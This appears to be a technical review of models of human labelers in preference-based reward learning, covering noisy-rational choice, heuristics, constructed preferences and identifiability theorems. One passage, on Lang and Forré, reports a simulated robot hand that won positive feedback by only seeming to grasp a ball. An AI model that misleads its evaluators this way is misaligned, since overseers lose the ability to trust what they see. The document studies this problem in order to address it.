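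Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee in which people accepted a gamble more often as its prize went up. The acceptance rate rose along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping from never to always. This fits the logistic rule, but it fits many other smooth rules equally well.

### What the noisy-rational model predicts

The model can be wrong in three testable ways, provided that the data come from one labeler whose scores stay fixed.

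Under the logistic rule, a labeler should not have a stable cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A more than half the time each, but the rule also requires much more. Suppose a labeler picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 4, and the logistic rule multiplies them, so the odds of A over C must be 6, a probability of about 0.86. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) sets out weaker requirements for the same case. Strong transitivity requires at least 0.8, the larger of the two probabilities. Moderate transitivity requires more than 0.6, the smaller one. Weak transitivity requires only at least 0.5, which is enough to rule out a cycle. A dataset can therefore contradict the logistic rule without containing any cycles.

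The choice should not depend on anything that doesn't affect the two scores, such as the order of the clips, the color of the car, the wording of the question or the presence of a third clip. This prediction can be tested only if the modeler decides in advance what the score may depend on. If the score may depend on the car's color, for example, then a choice that changes with color doesn't contradict the model.

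Errors should be concentrated on pairs with close scores, and two pairs with the same score gap should have the same error rate, however else the clips differ.

### Duplicates and similar options

People now usually illustrate Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's axiom with buses, as *Debreu's choice model* does. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the company adds a red bus that is otherwise the same. Under Luce's axiom all three options have equal weight, so the chance of taking the car falls from a half to a third. But a second color of bus is no reason to stop driving, so the chance of taking the car should stay at a half and the two buses should share the rest.

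The same problem affects robots that learn by watching people move, because there are usually many slightly different versions of any path. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route cuts the predicted chance of going left from 0.5 to 0.25. Their repair, called LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to everything on offer, itself included:

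P(option) ∝ exp(score) / sum of similarities to all options.

Three near-copies of a route then count as roughly one. To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked one group of people to choose between a left and a right route, and 47.5% chose left. A second group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% chose left. For this group, the ordinary rule predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result clearly counts against the ordinary rule in this setting. It is weaker evidence for LESS, because 37 people are too few to distinguish 41% from 47.5% or from a range of other values. People also favored one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

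Debreu's objection doesn't arise when a labeler sees only two clips, because there is no third option to duplicate. LESS also reduces to the ordinary logistic rule in this case. Each clip's similarity total is its similarity to itself plus its similarity to the other clip, so the two totals are equal and cancel out.

Similarity can still affect choices between two options by making them easier to compare. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which people picked the larger of two rectangles. People were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar, and 67% of the time when the shapes were less similar but the difference in area was the same. The logistic rule can't produce both figures from the same score gap and temperature.

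The model that He and Natenzon study divides the gap by a distance d between the options:

P(A over B) = F((u_A − u_B) / d(A, B)),

where F is any suitable increasing function. In effect, each pair has its own temperature. With the logistic function for F, the temperature for the dissimilar rectangles would have to be about two and a half times as high as for the similar ones. He and Natenzon prove that some model of this form fits a set of choice probabilities exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. This keeps the idea of a stable score and gives up the idea that only the gap matters.

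### Four shortcuts

The other camp doubts that people work out a full score. Kahneman's *A perspective on judgment and choice* describes heuristics as attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. A labeler asked which clip shows better driving might instead notice which one has a crash. Psychologists have specified several such shortcuts precisely enough to predict people's answers.

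**Take-the-best.** Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed this rule in 1996 for factual judgments, such as which of two cities is larger. Leaving out an opening step about whether the person recognizes both options, it works as follows:

1. Rank a set of yes-or-no cues by how reliably each one points to the right answer.
2. Check the top cue for both options. If only one option has it, choose that option and stop.
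3. Otherwise go to the next cue. If no cue separates the options, guess.

Suppose a labeler compares delivery clips by checking three cues in order: no collision, package delivered, and stayed on the road. A clip that meets only the first cue beats a clip that meets only the other two, because the labeler stops at the first cue that differs. When the labeler knows every cue, this rule can't produce a cycle, and it always picks the same winner as a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

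The noisy-rational model and take-the-best predict different patterns of error. Under the weighted sum, a clip with only the first cue beats a clip with only the other two by 4 to 3, while a clip with all three cues beats a clip with none by 7 to 0. At a temperature of 2, the noisy-rational model predicts 38% errors in the first case and 3% in the second. Under take-the-best, the labeler looks at only the first cue in both cases, so slips such as pressing the wrong button should be equally common in each, rather than concentrated on close pairs.

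**Elimination by aspects.** Tversky's rule from 1972 treats each option as a set of aspects with different weights. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, describe the procedure:

1. Find the aspects that some, but not all, of the remaining options have.
2. Pick one of these aspects at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Drop every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left.

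With two options, the person ignores every aspect they share, and the chance of choosing A is

P(A over B) = weight of aspects only A has / weight of aspects only one of them has.

In an example that He and Natenzon trace to Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, so the shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony share no aspects and each have a weight of 6, and the bell has a weight of 1. The child always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, because the bell is the only aspect that differs, but picks it over the pony with a probability of only 7/13, or about 0.54. Under the logistic rule, if the plain bicycle and the pony are equally attractive and the bell nearly always settles the choice between bicycles, the child should also nearly always pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

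Elimination by aspects violates the prediction that equal gaps produce equal error rates. With three or more options, it also violates Luce's axiom, because adding a near-copy of one option mostly takes choices away from that option. In choices between pairs, it never produces a majority cycle, because it is a special case of the model with distances.

Under the **peak-end rule**, a person judges an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and ignores how long it went on. Kahneman and several colleagues developed the rule in the 1990s from studies of how people remember unpleasant experiences. For example, a clip with rewards of −1, −8 and −8 has a peak-end score of −8, because its peak and its end are both −8. If the clip runs for one more step with a reward of −3, the sum of the rewards falls from −17 to −20, but the peak-end score rises to −5.5. A labeler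 who follows the rule therefore prefers the longer clip, even though it is the same clip with another bad step added.

Chan and colleagues simulate a related bias, which they call extremal, in people choosing actions. In its limiting form, the person aims for the highest single reward along the way and ignores the total.

The peak-end rule is a shortcut in the score, so it can't produce cycles if the labeler applies it consistently. But if the labeler cares about the total, the rule makes choices depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as which moment came last.

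**Myopic evaluation.** A myopic labeler looks only a short way ahead. Chan and colleagues model this with either a steeper discount on later rewards or a fixed horizon of h steps, after which nothing counts. They apply these models to people who act, but the models also apply to people who judge clips. With a fixed horizon, a clip's score is the sum of its rewards plus the best total available in the next h steps.

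In the eight-cell corridor, clip A moved two steps toward a goal worth 10 and ended three steps away from it. Clip B moved two steps in the other direction and picked up a coin worth 1. With a horizon of two steps, clip A scores −2 − 2 = −4 and clip B scores −1 − 2 = −3, so the labeler prefers clip B. A horizon of three steps reaches the goal from clip A, which then scores 5 while clip B scores −4. A horizon of seven steps reaches the goal from both clips, and the gap narrows to 3. A horizon of zero is the same as partial return, so whether judging by partial return is a shortcut depends on whether the labeler cares about what happens later.

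A myopic labeler with a fixed horizon is consistent, and their preferences contain no cycles. Their errors are systematic because they occur whenever the payoff lies just beyond the horizon, even if one clip is far better than the other.

### Preferences made up on the spot

All these shortcuts require labelers to have stable concerns, even if they apply them crudely. A more radical view is that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference.

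In the classic example, which Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971, one bet offers a good chance of a small win and another offers a small chance of a large win. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher price for the riskier one. The usual interpretation is that people focus on the amount of money when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. Rieskamp and colleagues note, however, that the psychological causes remain controversial. Slovic's 1995 paper "The Construction of Preference" developed the general view that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

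A labeler could do the same with clips, choosing clip A in a direct comparison but giving clip B a higher mark out of ten. This would contradict the prediction that wording and format don't matter. No choice of temperature could account for it, because one set of scores can't rank each clip above the other.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this view to the answers that developers use to train language models. They accept that when a person prefers one answer in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference, as random utility does. They object to doing the same when the person has no view and answers only because the task requires it, or when the answer depends on something a system should not learn, such as presentation order. All three cases can produce the same 75%, so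 developers can't tell from the percentage alone which one the system is learning from.

### A cycle from three sensible judgments

Thresholds can produce the stable cycles that the noisy-rational model rules out. Suppose a labeler compares clips of a delivery robot on three features, each rated from 0 to 10.

| Clip | Distance kept from people | Progress toward the address | Smoothness | Weighted sum (weights 5, 3, 2) |
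|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 5 | 56 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 7 | 49 |

The labeler looks at one feature at a time and ignores small differences:

1. If the clips differ by 3 or more on distance from people, choose the safer one.
2. If not, and they differ by 3 or more on progress, choose the one with more progress.
3. If not, choose the smoother one.

X and Y differ by only 2 on distance, so the labeler compares them on progress and chooses Y. Y and Z differ by only 2 on distance and 1 on progress, so the labeler compares them on smoothness and chooses Z. X and Z differ by 4 on distance, so the labeler chooses X on distance alone. The labeler's preferences therefore form a cycle, with Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

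The weighted sum ranks X above Y above Z. Other weights would give other rankings, but none would give a cycle, because the differences X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X always add up to zero and so can't all be positive or all negative.

Adding noise doesn't help the weighted sum. Suppose the labeler follows the threshold rule but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. On these three pairs, the logistic rule does best by giving every clip the same score, which yields a log loss of 0.69. A model that uses the threshold rule and the 10% error rate gets 0.33.

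The construction comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used it to obtain cycles from some students he had selected for the purpose. In his example, an employer hires the more intelligent applicant unless the test scores are within 3 points, and then hires the more experienced one. This rule is reasonable when the test is unreliable, but it can still lead to a cycle.

Cycles can arise even when a labeler uses all the information. Tversky considered people who compare options one feature at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. He proved that with three or more features, such a person is sure to avoid cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference, which makes the rule a weighted sum. Suppose a labeler weights all three features equally but squares each difference, so that large differences count for more.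 Against X, Y loses 4 on distance, gains 16 on progress and loses 4 on smoothness, so it wins by 8. By the same method, Z beats Y by 11 and X beats Z by 3, which produces the same cycle as before.

### How much a weighted sum can absorb

A defender of the noisy-rational model can accept this and reply that such cases are rare in ordinary data. Three yes-or-no cues make eight possible clips and 28 pairs. An equally weighted sum of the cues agrees with take-the-best on 21 pairs, ties on six and disagrees on only one. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the sum agrees on all 28. Good clips also tend to be good in several ways, which leaves even fewer pairs where the rules disagree.

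The two camps also overlap. Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects is itself a random utility model. If each aspect's importance fluctuates with the kind of noise that leads to the logistic rule, and the person works through the aspects in order of importance at that moment, the choice probabilities are exactly Tversky's. The ordinary logistic rule is the special case in which each option has a single aspect of its own. On this view, the randomness enters when something catches the labeler's attention, before the final comparison.

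Even a cycle in a dataset may not come from a shortcut. Suppose three labelers each have a consistent ranking: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues show that no single set of scores can fit these majorities. One person who switched among the three rankings with their mood would produce the same pattern. So a cycle contradicts the logistic rule with fixed scores but not random utility in general, and in pooled data it may reflect only disagreement between people.

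Proponents of heuristics reply that good average fit is a weak test. If cyclic triples like X, Y and Z made up 3% of the comparisons, predicting them no better than a coin flip would raise the overall log loss by only about 0.01. A stronger test is whether the remaining errors have a pattern. If errors are random and depend only on the gap, pairs with the same gap should have the same error rate regardless of their similarity, their clip length or which feature differs. Under each proposed shortcut, the error rate should vary with some property of the pairs even when the gap is the same.

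| Rule | Majority cycles in one labeler? | Where a fitted logistic model should go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable score with logistic errors | No | Nowhere in particular |
| Take-the-best, all cues known | No | Pairs where the top cue favors one clip and the rest favor the other: too few errors |
| Elimination by aspects | No | Too few errors when clips share most aspects, too many when they share few |
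| One feature at a time with thresholds | Yes | Pairs where a difference falls just above or below a threshold |
| Peak-end rule | No | Clips with a bad stretch and a mild ending: rated too highly |
| Myopic evaluation | No | Pairs where the payoff comes just after the horizon |
| Preference constructed during questioning | Possible | The same pair under a different wording or format |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that noise alone can't account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice. Collecting more answers averages out random error, but it doesn't correct for a shortcut that most labelers share.

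Both sides can protect their models by adding flexibility. The noisy-rational side can let the temperature vary with similarity, which He and Natenzon argue is a reasonable tradeoff. With five options, moderate transitivity still rules out more than 16 in 17 of the patterns that weak transitivity allows, so the model can still fail. The heuristic side has more freedom, because three features can come in six orders, each with its own thresholds, and different labelers may notice different features. Tversky recognized this problem, so he chose displays that made the features obvious and then selected people whose early answers fit the rule. Researchers can explain almost any pattern if they choose the shortcut after seeing the answers, so they have to fix the features and their order before the test.

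## What comparison data can and cannot reveal in principle

More answers reduce sampling error, but they cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same answers. To find such cases, researchers ask what they could learn from unlimited data. Learning the reward function when they already know how labelers choose is easier than learning how labelers choose.

### When the model is known

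In 2022, Knox and colleagues defined when a model of how people compare behaviors is identifiable. In their setup, a learner knows everything about a task except the reward function and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward t steps away count for γ^t of its full size. A simulated labeler follows the model exactly and compares every possible pair of clips of a fixed length, infinitely many times. The learner assumes the same model and picks the reward function and discount factor with the lowest log loss. The model is identifiable if every such pick gives the same optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor, whatever the task, clip length and true rewards.

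By this standard, the learner can get the rewards wrong as long as it identifies the best behavior. But the guarantee has to hold in every task, so one counterexample refutes it.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret meets the standard:

1. The true reward function reproduces the labeler's choice probabilities exactly, and no other can achieve a lower log loss. Any reward function that ties with it must therefore reproduce the same probabilities.
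2. A clip with less regret wins more than half the time, so these probabilities rank all the clips by regret. The learned and true reward functions give the same ranking.
3. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and more than zero otherwise. The clips at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly those that show perfect play.
4. An action is optimal in a given state exactly when some top-ranked clip contains it there. Both reward functions have the same top-ranked clips, so they have the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

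The proof works because the lowest possible regret is zero under every reward function. It requires only that labelers choose the behavior with lower regret more than half the time and choose each equally often when regrets are tied, so it covers labelers who never make mistakes as well as noisy ones.

The theorem's assumption is nearly as strong as its conclusion, though, because a regret labeler already recognizes optimal behavior and the learner only has to copy what the labeler favors. Marklund and Van Roy show that when the labeler is wrong about how the environment works, the learner recovers the policy that would be best if the labeler were right.

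### What partial return leaves open

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a fixed prize the other half. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but if the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe option is better. A labeler who adds up rewards without error ranks the three possible clips in the same order in both cases, with the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, so we can't learn from these comparisons whether the agent should gamble, however many we collect.

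A regret labeler's answers do change with the prize. With a prize of 11, the winning and losing clips tie, and both beat the safe one. With a prize of 9, the safe clip beats both. Knox and colleagues, who constructed the example, use utility theory to explain the difference. A ranking of outcomes shows which outcome is better but not by how much, and a decision under risk depends on the size of that gap. The change in expected return has the same weakness as partial return here, because it also gives the agent credit for luck.

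Partial return can fail even in a deterministic task. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a quick exit with a penalty of 10, or by a longer route of two steps with equal penalties. The longer route is better if each step has a penalty of 3, for a total of 6, and worse if each has a penalty of 7, for a total of 14. But if the clips last one step, an error-free labeler compares the quick exit with a single step of the longer route, and prefers that step in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any clip length by making the longer route one step longer than the clip.

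Two other failures occur even when the answers are noisy. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds cT to the partial return of a clip with T steps. If both clips have the same length, the additions cancel and the choice probabilities don't change. In the corridor with a penalty of 1 per step, adding 2 turns the penalty into a reward of 1. The labeler's answers stay the same, but the agent should now avoid the goal for as long as possible, since reaching it ends the episode. The constant is harmless if episodes never end, or if all episodes from a given state have the same length.

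The same ambiguity arises in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), where pairwise answers identify the reward only up to an additive constant, so the proofs cannot work with rewards directly. Knox and colleagues met the problem in their own experiments and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. Their 2023 paper describes another remedy, which is to let clips run past the end of the episode with a reward of 0 for each extra step. The constant then applies to fewer steps in a clip that reaches the goal early, so it affects the answers.

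The last failure is that partial return cannot identify the discount factor, γ, from one-step clips. Suppose an agent can collect 3 now, or wait one step for nothing and then collect 4. Waiting is better if γ is 0.9, since 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and worse if γ is 0.5. A one-step clip contains no delayed reward, so its partial return is the same under both values. Under the regret model, γ does affect the labeler's answers, because waiting has zero regret at 0.9 and a regret of 1 at 0.5. Knox and colleagues consider this failure important because developers of language models commonly treat a whole response as a one-step clip. They also warn that people do not typically discount future rewards at a constant rate, so there may be no true γ for a learner to recover.

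### How random error can help

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach a much more favorable conclusion about partial return because they allow more kinds of comparison. They assume that the discount factor is known and that labelers compare clips of every length, including empty ones, with logistic errors. The answers then determine the reward for every step that can occur in the environment. For example, comparing a single step with an empty clip reveals the size of that step's reward, which fixes the constant.

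Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, noisy comparisons are less ambiguous about rewards than error-free ones. Doubling every reward does not change an error-free ranking, and in some environments much larger distortions do not change it either.

Comparing error rates can be impractical when the labeler is very accurate, as the gamble shows. The labeler prefers winning to the safe option by a gap equal to the prize, and the safe option to losing by a gap of 10. If errors become rarer as the gap widens, the agent should gamble exactly when the labeler makes fewer errors on the first comparison. With a prize of 11 and a temperature of 10, the labeler picks the winning clip over the safe one 75% of the time, and the safe clip over the losing one 73% of the time. Telling these percentages apart reliably takes about 4,000 answers on each pair. At a temperature of 1, the labeler errs about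 once in 60,000 answers on the first pair and once in 22,000 on the second, and telling these rates apart reliably takes about 300,000 answers on each.

The method also depends on what causes the errors. If a labeler never misjudges a pair but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the answers again reveal only the order. If similar clips are easier to compare, as in the model that He and Natenzon study, a low error rate may reflect similarity instead of a large gap. Researchers could avoid relying on errors by asking people to choose between lotteries over whole episodes. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between such lotteries determine the reward function closely enough to find the best policy.

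*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still says that regret has better identifiability than partial return. This is true for error-free answers and for clips of equal length. But with logistic errors, clips of every length and a known discount factor, both models identify the optimal policies.

### When the environment changes

Identifying the best policies in one environment does not guarantee good behavior in another. Luck does not affect a clip's regret, so a regret labeler's answers reveal only the average reward of an action. In the gamble with a prize of 11, the average is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if winning paid 1 and losing cost nothing, so the labeler would give the same answers. If the chance of winning then fell to 40%, the true average would drop to −1.6 and the agent should decline. But a learner that had inferred rewards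 of 1 and 0 would calculate an average of 0.4 and keep gambling.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the data do not determine how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes. If the action's consequences then change, the data place no limit on its average reward in the new environment. The result applies only if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself.

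Partial return labels do better here because, with logistic errors, the learner can infer from them how far apart the outcomes worth 11, 0 and −10 are, and then work out the best choice at any odds. Regret labels are more direct evidence about what to do in the current environment, but partial return labels can be more useful when the environment changes.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem covers labelers who may be wrong about the environment. It concerns a person who has preferences between clips and also between lotteries over futures that never end. The theorem has two axioms:

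- Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
- The person has a picture, possibly a false one, of how the agent will act and how the world works. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery over futures that would follow it according to this picture.

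The picture also requires that the agent's starting state not affect how often it visits each state in the long run.

The first part of the theorem is that some reward function r and value function V rank clips by bootstrapped return exactly as the person does. The second is that in any such pair, r correctly expresses the person's preferences between futures. A learner can therefore fit both functions to the person's answers, discard V and keep r as a representation of the person's goals.

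The central part of the proof compares clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Any two candidate reward functions can be rescaled so that the best step is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Suppose they still disagree about another step, which is worth 0.7 under the first and 0.5 under the second. A long clip that repeats this step can be compared with an equally long clip in which 60% of the steps are the best one and 40% are the worst. The mixed clip averages 0.6 per step, so it is worth less than the repeated step under the first candidate and more under the second. At most one candidate can therefore match the person's choices. Candidates that match all the choices can differ only by a positive scale and a constant, and the constant doesn't matter because the futures never end.

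Mixing good and bad steps works like a gamble, so the theorem does not require the person to make errors. However, the person must judge clips of unlimited length. The proof also uses clips in which the agent jumps between arbitrary states, which may be impossible in the real environment. Marklund and Van Roy note that short clips can be enough if the person's errors follow the logistic rule.

They tested the logistic version in a simulation on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated labelers wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the grid wrapped around and so put a high value on every corner. Both compared short clips of random moves.

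The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per cell, to reach a typical error of 0.1, which is a lot for such a simple goal. Larger value estimates presumably slowed learning because the forecast then determined most answers, so the answers contained less information about the rewards. That would also explain why making every clip end in the same cell helped most when the estimates were large.

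They also worked out when a learner that assumes the wrong model would still recover the person's goals from unlimited data:

| How the labeler scores clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | Yes, in that environment | Yes, in that environment | Yes, in that environment |
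| Regret, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero. It does not protect against a regret labeler with false beliefs, because the error affects the score of every step, not just the forecast at the end. If a labeler uses bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return, what the learner infers can depend on which pairs the labeler sees. An action that often appears just before a promising final state will seem better than it is.

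### Whether answers can reveal the model

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues write partial return and regret with the same formula. A clip's score is the sum over its steps of some function g, and the logistic rule turns the scores of two clips into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Under partial return, g is the reward for the step. Under regret, g is the advantage of the action. If a neural network can learn any g, both assumptions lead to the same calculation, the same fitted function and the same log loss, so you cannot tell from the fit whether g is a reward or an advantage.

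But not every function can be an advantage. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and an advantage does not depend on what happens after the action. One-step clips reveal g only up to a constant, so they cannot show that the best action scores zero. They can test two consequences of regret:

- The best action has the same score in every state.
- Two clips of the same action in the same state tie, even if one turned out well and the other badly.

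For example, one clip might show a car driving correctly on an empty road, and another a car braking correctly just before an unavoidable collision. Neither driver could have done better, so a labeler who judges only by regret is indifferent between the clips. A labeler who consistently prefers the empty road is not judging by regret alone.

These tests can provide evidence against regret but not against partial return, because any set of one-step scores is a possible reward function, including a set that passes both tests. Longer clips can test whether the scores of separate steps add up. This could detect a peak-end labeler, but it cannot separate partial return from regret, because both assume that the scores add up. To compare the two fairly, a researcher has to know the rewards in advance.

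With known rewards and no chance in the task, several models become special cases of a formula that Knox and colleagues introduced in 2022:

score = a × V\*(start) + b × partial return + c × V\*(end).

The weights (a, b, c) are (0, 1, 0) for partial return, (−1, 1, 1) for the negative of regret, and (0, 1, 1) for bootstrapped return with accurate estimates. If errors are logistic and the three quantities vary independently across the pairs, enough answers will reveal the weights up to a common scale.

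### Comparisons on which the models agree

For some pairs of clips, different scores always lead to the same choice probabilities. The table assumes no discounting and, except where noted, accurate beliefs.

| Condition | Scores that give the same answers |
|---|---|
| No chance in the task | Regret and change in expected return |
| Both clips start in the same state | Change in expected return and bootstrapped return |
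| Both clips end in the same state | Partial return and bootstrapped return, even if the labeler's estimates are wrong |
| Both clips finish the episode | Partial return and bootstrapped return |
| Both clips start in the same state and finish the episode | Partial return, bootstrapped return and change in expected return |
| The same, with no chance in the task | All of these and regret |

Each line follows from the definitions, because the terms on which the scores differ are either zero or the same for both clips.

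If the rewards are unknown, clips with the same start are even less informative. The value of the last state equals the value of the first state plus all the changes in value along the way:

V(end) = V(start) + sum over steps of [V(s′) − V(s)].

Suppose one labeler judges clips by bootstrapped return with rewards r, while another makes no forecast and just adds up a different reward, r + V(s′) − V(s). Their scores for a clip differ only by V(start), which cancels when both clips start in the same state, so the two labelers give the same answers. Two responses to the same prompt also share a starting state. If the reward function is unrestricted, comparing them therefore cannot show whether a person is rewarding what a response contains or what they expect to follow from it.

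### Scale, error curves and mixed groups

The choice rule is also only partly identifiable. Comparison data can't distinguish a higher temperature from proportionally smaller rewards. If one labeler has twice the temperature of another but the same rewards, a learner that assumes equal temperatures will infer that the first labeler's rewards are half as large.

The shape of the error curve is hard to determine too. Suppose a labeler prefers clip A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Logistic errors imply that the labeler prefers A to C 94% of the time, and normally distributed errors imply 95%. Telling the two curves apart takes a few thousand answers on each of the three pairs, from a labeler whose scores stay fixed. Answers on a single pair can't distinguish them, because either curve can fit any percentage by adjusting the gap in scores.

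Pooling answers from different people hides more. Suppose half of a group ranks three clips A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. If half the group ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, every pair would still split evenly, although everyone would now put C in the middle instead of B. Labelers who guess at random produce the same data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that, in general, pairwise answers cannot identify the mix of preferences among labelers, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. If each person answers all three pairs and the researcher records who gave which answers, each person's answers amount to such a ranking when they are consistent.

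### Reward and irrationality

If the researcher assumes nothing about how labelers choose, comparison data cannot determine even the sign of the reward function. Any model that fits the answers will make the same predictions if the researcher reverses the sign of every score and supposes that the labeler always tries to pick the worse clip.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that, for observed actions, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations are simpler than both. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. In another, every action the person takes is worth 1 to them and every other action is worth 0. This ambiguity can lead to large losses, because for any policy an agent adopts, some reward function consistent with the person's behavior makes the agent's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

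It seems reasonable to assume that labelers are at least trying to pick the better clip. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation, but not false beliefs or shortcuts. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that comparisons may need weaker assumptions than observed actions do, because a clip shows outcomes and people can judge whether those outcomes serve their goals. Their theorem still assumes that the labeler correctly sees what happened in the clip.

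Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave it positive feedback because they thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré describe behavior by a list of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and assume that a labeler's rating is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present. The learner is given these beliefs but not the weights. In most of the theory, the labeler reports the rating as a number instead of choosing between clips.

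A false belief does not mislead the learner in this setting, because the learner can attribute the high rating to grasping the ball, which is what the labeler thought they saw. A belief that never varies does cause a problem. Suppose the robot sometimes scratches the table out of view of the camera, and the labeler always assumes that it has not. Then no rating depends on how much the labeler minds scratches, so the learner cannot infer it.

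To state this generally, let ε(o) be the list of features that the labeler believes are present after seeing recording o, and λ(ξ) the list of features truly present in behavior ξ. A change w in the weights goes undetected if

ε(o) · w = 0 for every recording o.

This ambiguity matters if λ(ξ) · w is not zero for some possible behavior ξ. Lang and Forré prove that no such ambiguity remains if every true list λ(ξ) is a weighted combination of the lists ε(o) that the labeler believes at some point. In the example, one recording in which the labeler sees a scratch would be enough, even if the robot also grasped the ball in it, because the learner could compare that recording's rating with the rating for grasping alone.

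This guarantee holds only if the researcher knows the labeler's beliefs in advance. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing a richer model that can represent everything the true belief model can. If the richer model leaves no ambiguity of its own, the learner can recover the labeler's values without knowing exactly what the labeler believed.

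## Experiments and datasets that can separate the models

Because researchers usually collect comparisons to train a system, many of the pairs are of little use for working out how the labeler chose. To separate the models, an experiment needs deliberately chosen pairs and, for most scores, a reward function the researcher already knows.

### Teaching labelers a reward

The simplest way to know labelers' reward function is to teach it to them. In the delivery task of Knox and colleagues, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. The van earns $1 for a coin and $50 for reaching the destination, and loses $1 for a roadblock and $50 for hitting a sheep. Labelers first drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two of these rules, then drove it twice on the map used for the comparisons. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad driving would be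 easy to spot but the best route would be hard to find from most cells. This makes the task a harder test of the regret model, which assumes that labelers recognize optimal behavior.

They recruited 143 people, then dropped 58 for low scores on a quiz about the task and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without, leaving 50. The sheep filter is a slight problem because it selects people by the answers under study. It probably does little to favor either score, since partial return and regret both nearly always rank the clip with the collision lower, but it removes some of the errors that would be useful for studying choice rules.

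A looser method is to tell people which behavior is preferred. In a robot study in *CRED* (2026), the preferred behavior was to avoid carrying objects over electronics. The researchers represented this with reward weights of −2.0 for electronics, −1.0 for path length and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories, before rescaling. Such an instruction tells labelers what to avoid, but they could hardly infer from it that electronics matter twice as much as path length. This may be good enough for checking whether a learned reward is roughly right, but it is less suitable for comparing scores, because regret depends on exactly how the labeler trades one feature off against another.

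### Pairs on which the models disagree

Four pairs of clips are enough to tell five scores apart, because each score produces a different pattern of answers. In the table, each step has a reward of −1, values assume optimal play, and each entry is the probability of choosing the first clip under the logistic rule at temperature 1.

| Pair | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return, accurate beliefs | Distance to the goal in the last frame |
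|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start: two steps toward the goal, or two steps away | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same end: the agent arrives from farther away, or backs away from next to the goal | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same decision to enter a one-way random tunnel: it comes out one step from the goal, or five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same start, both reach the goal: directly, or after one step the wrong way | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

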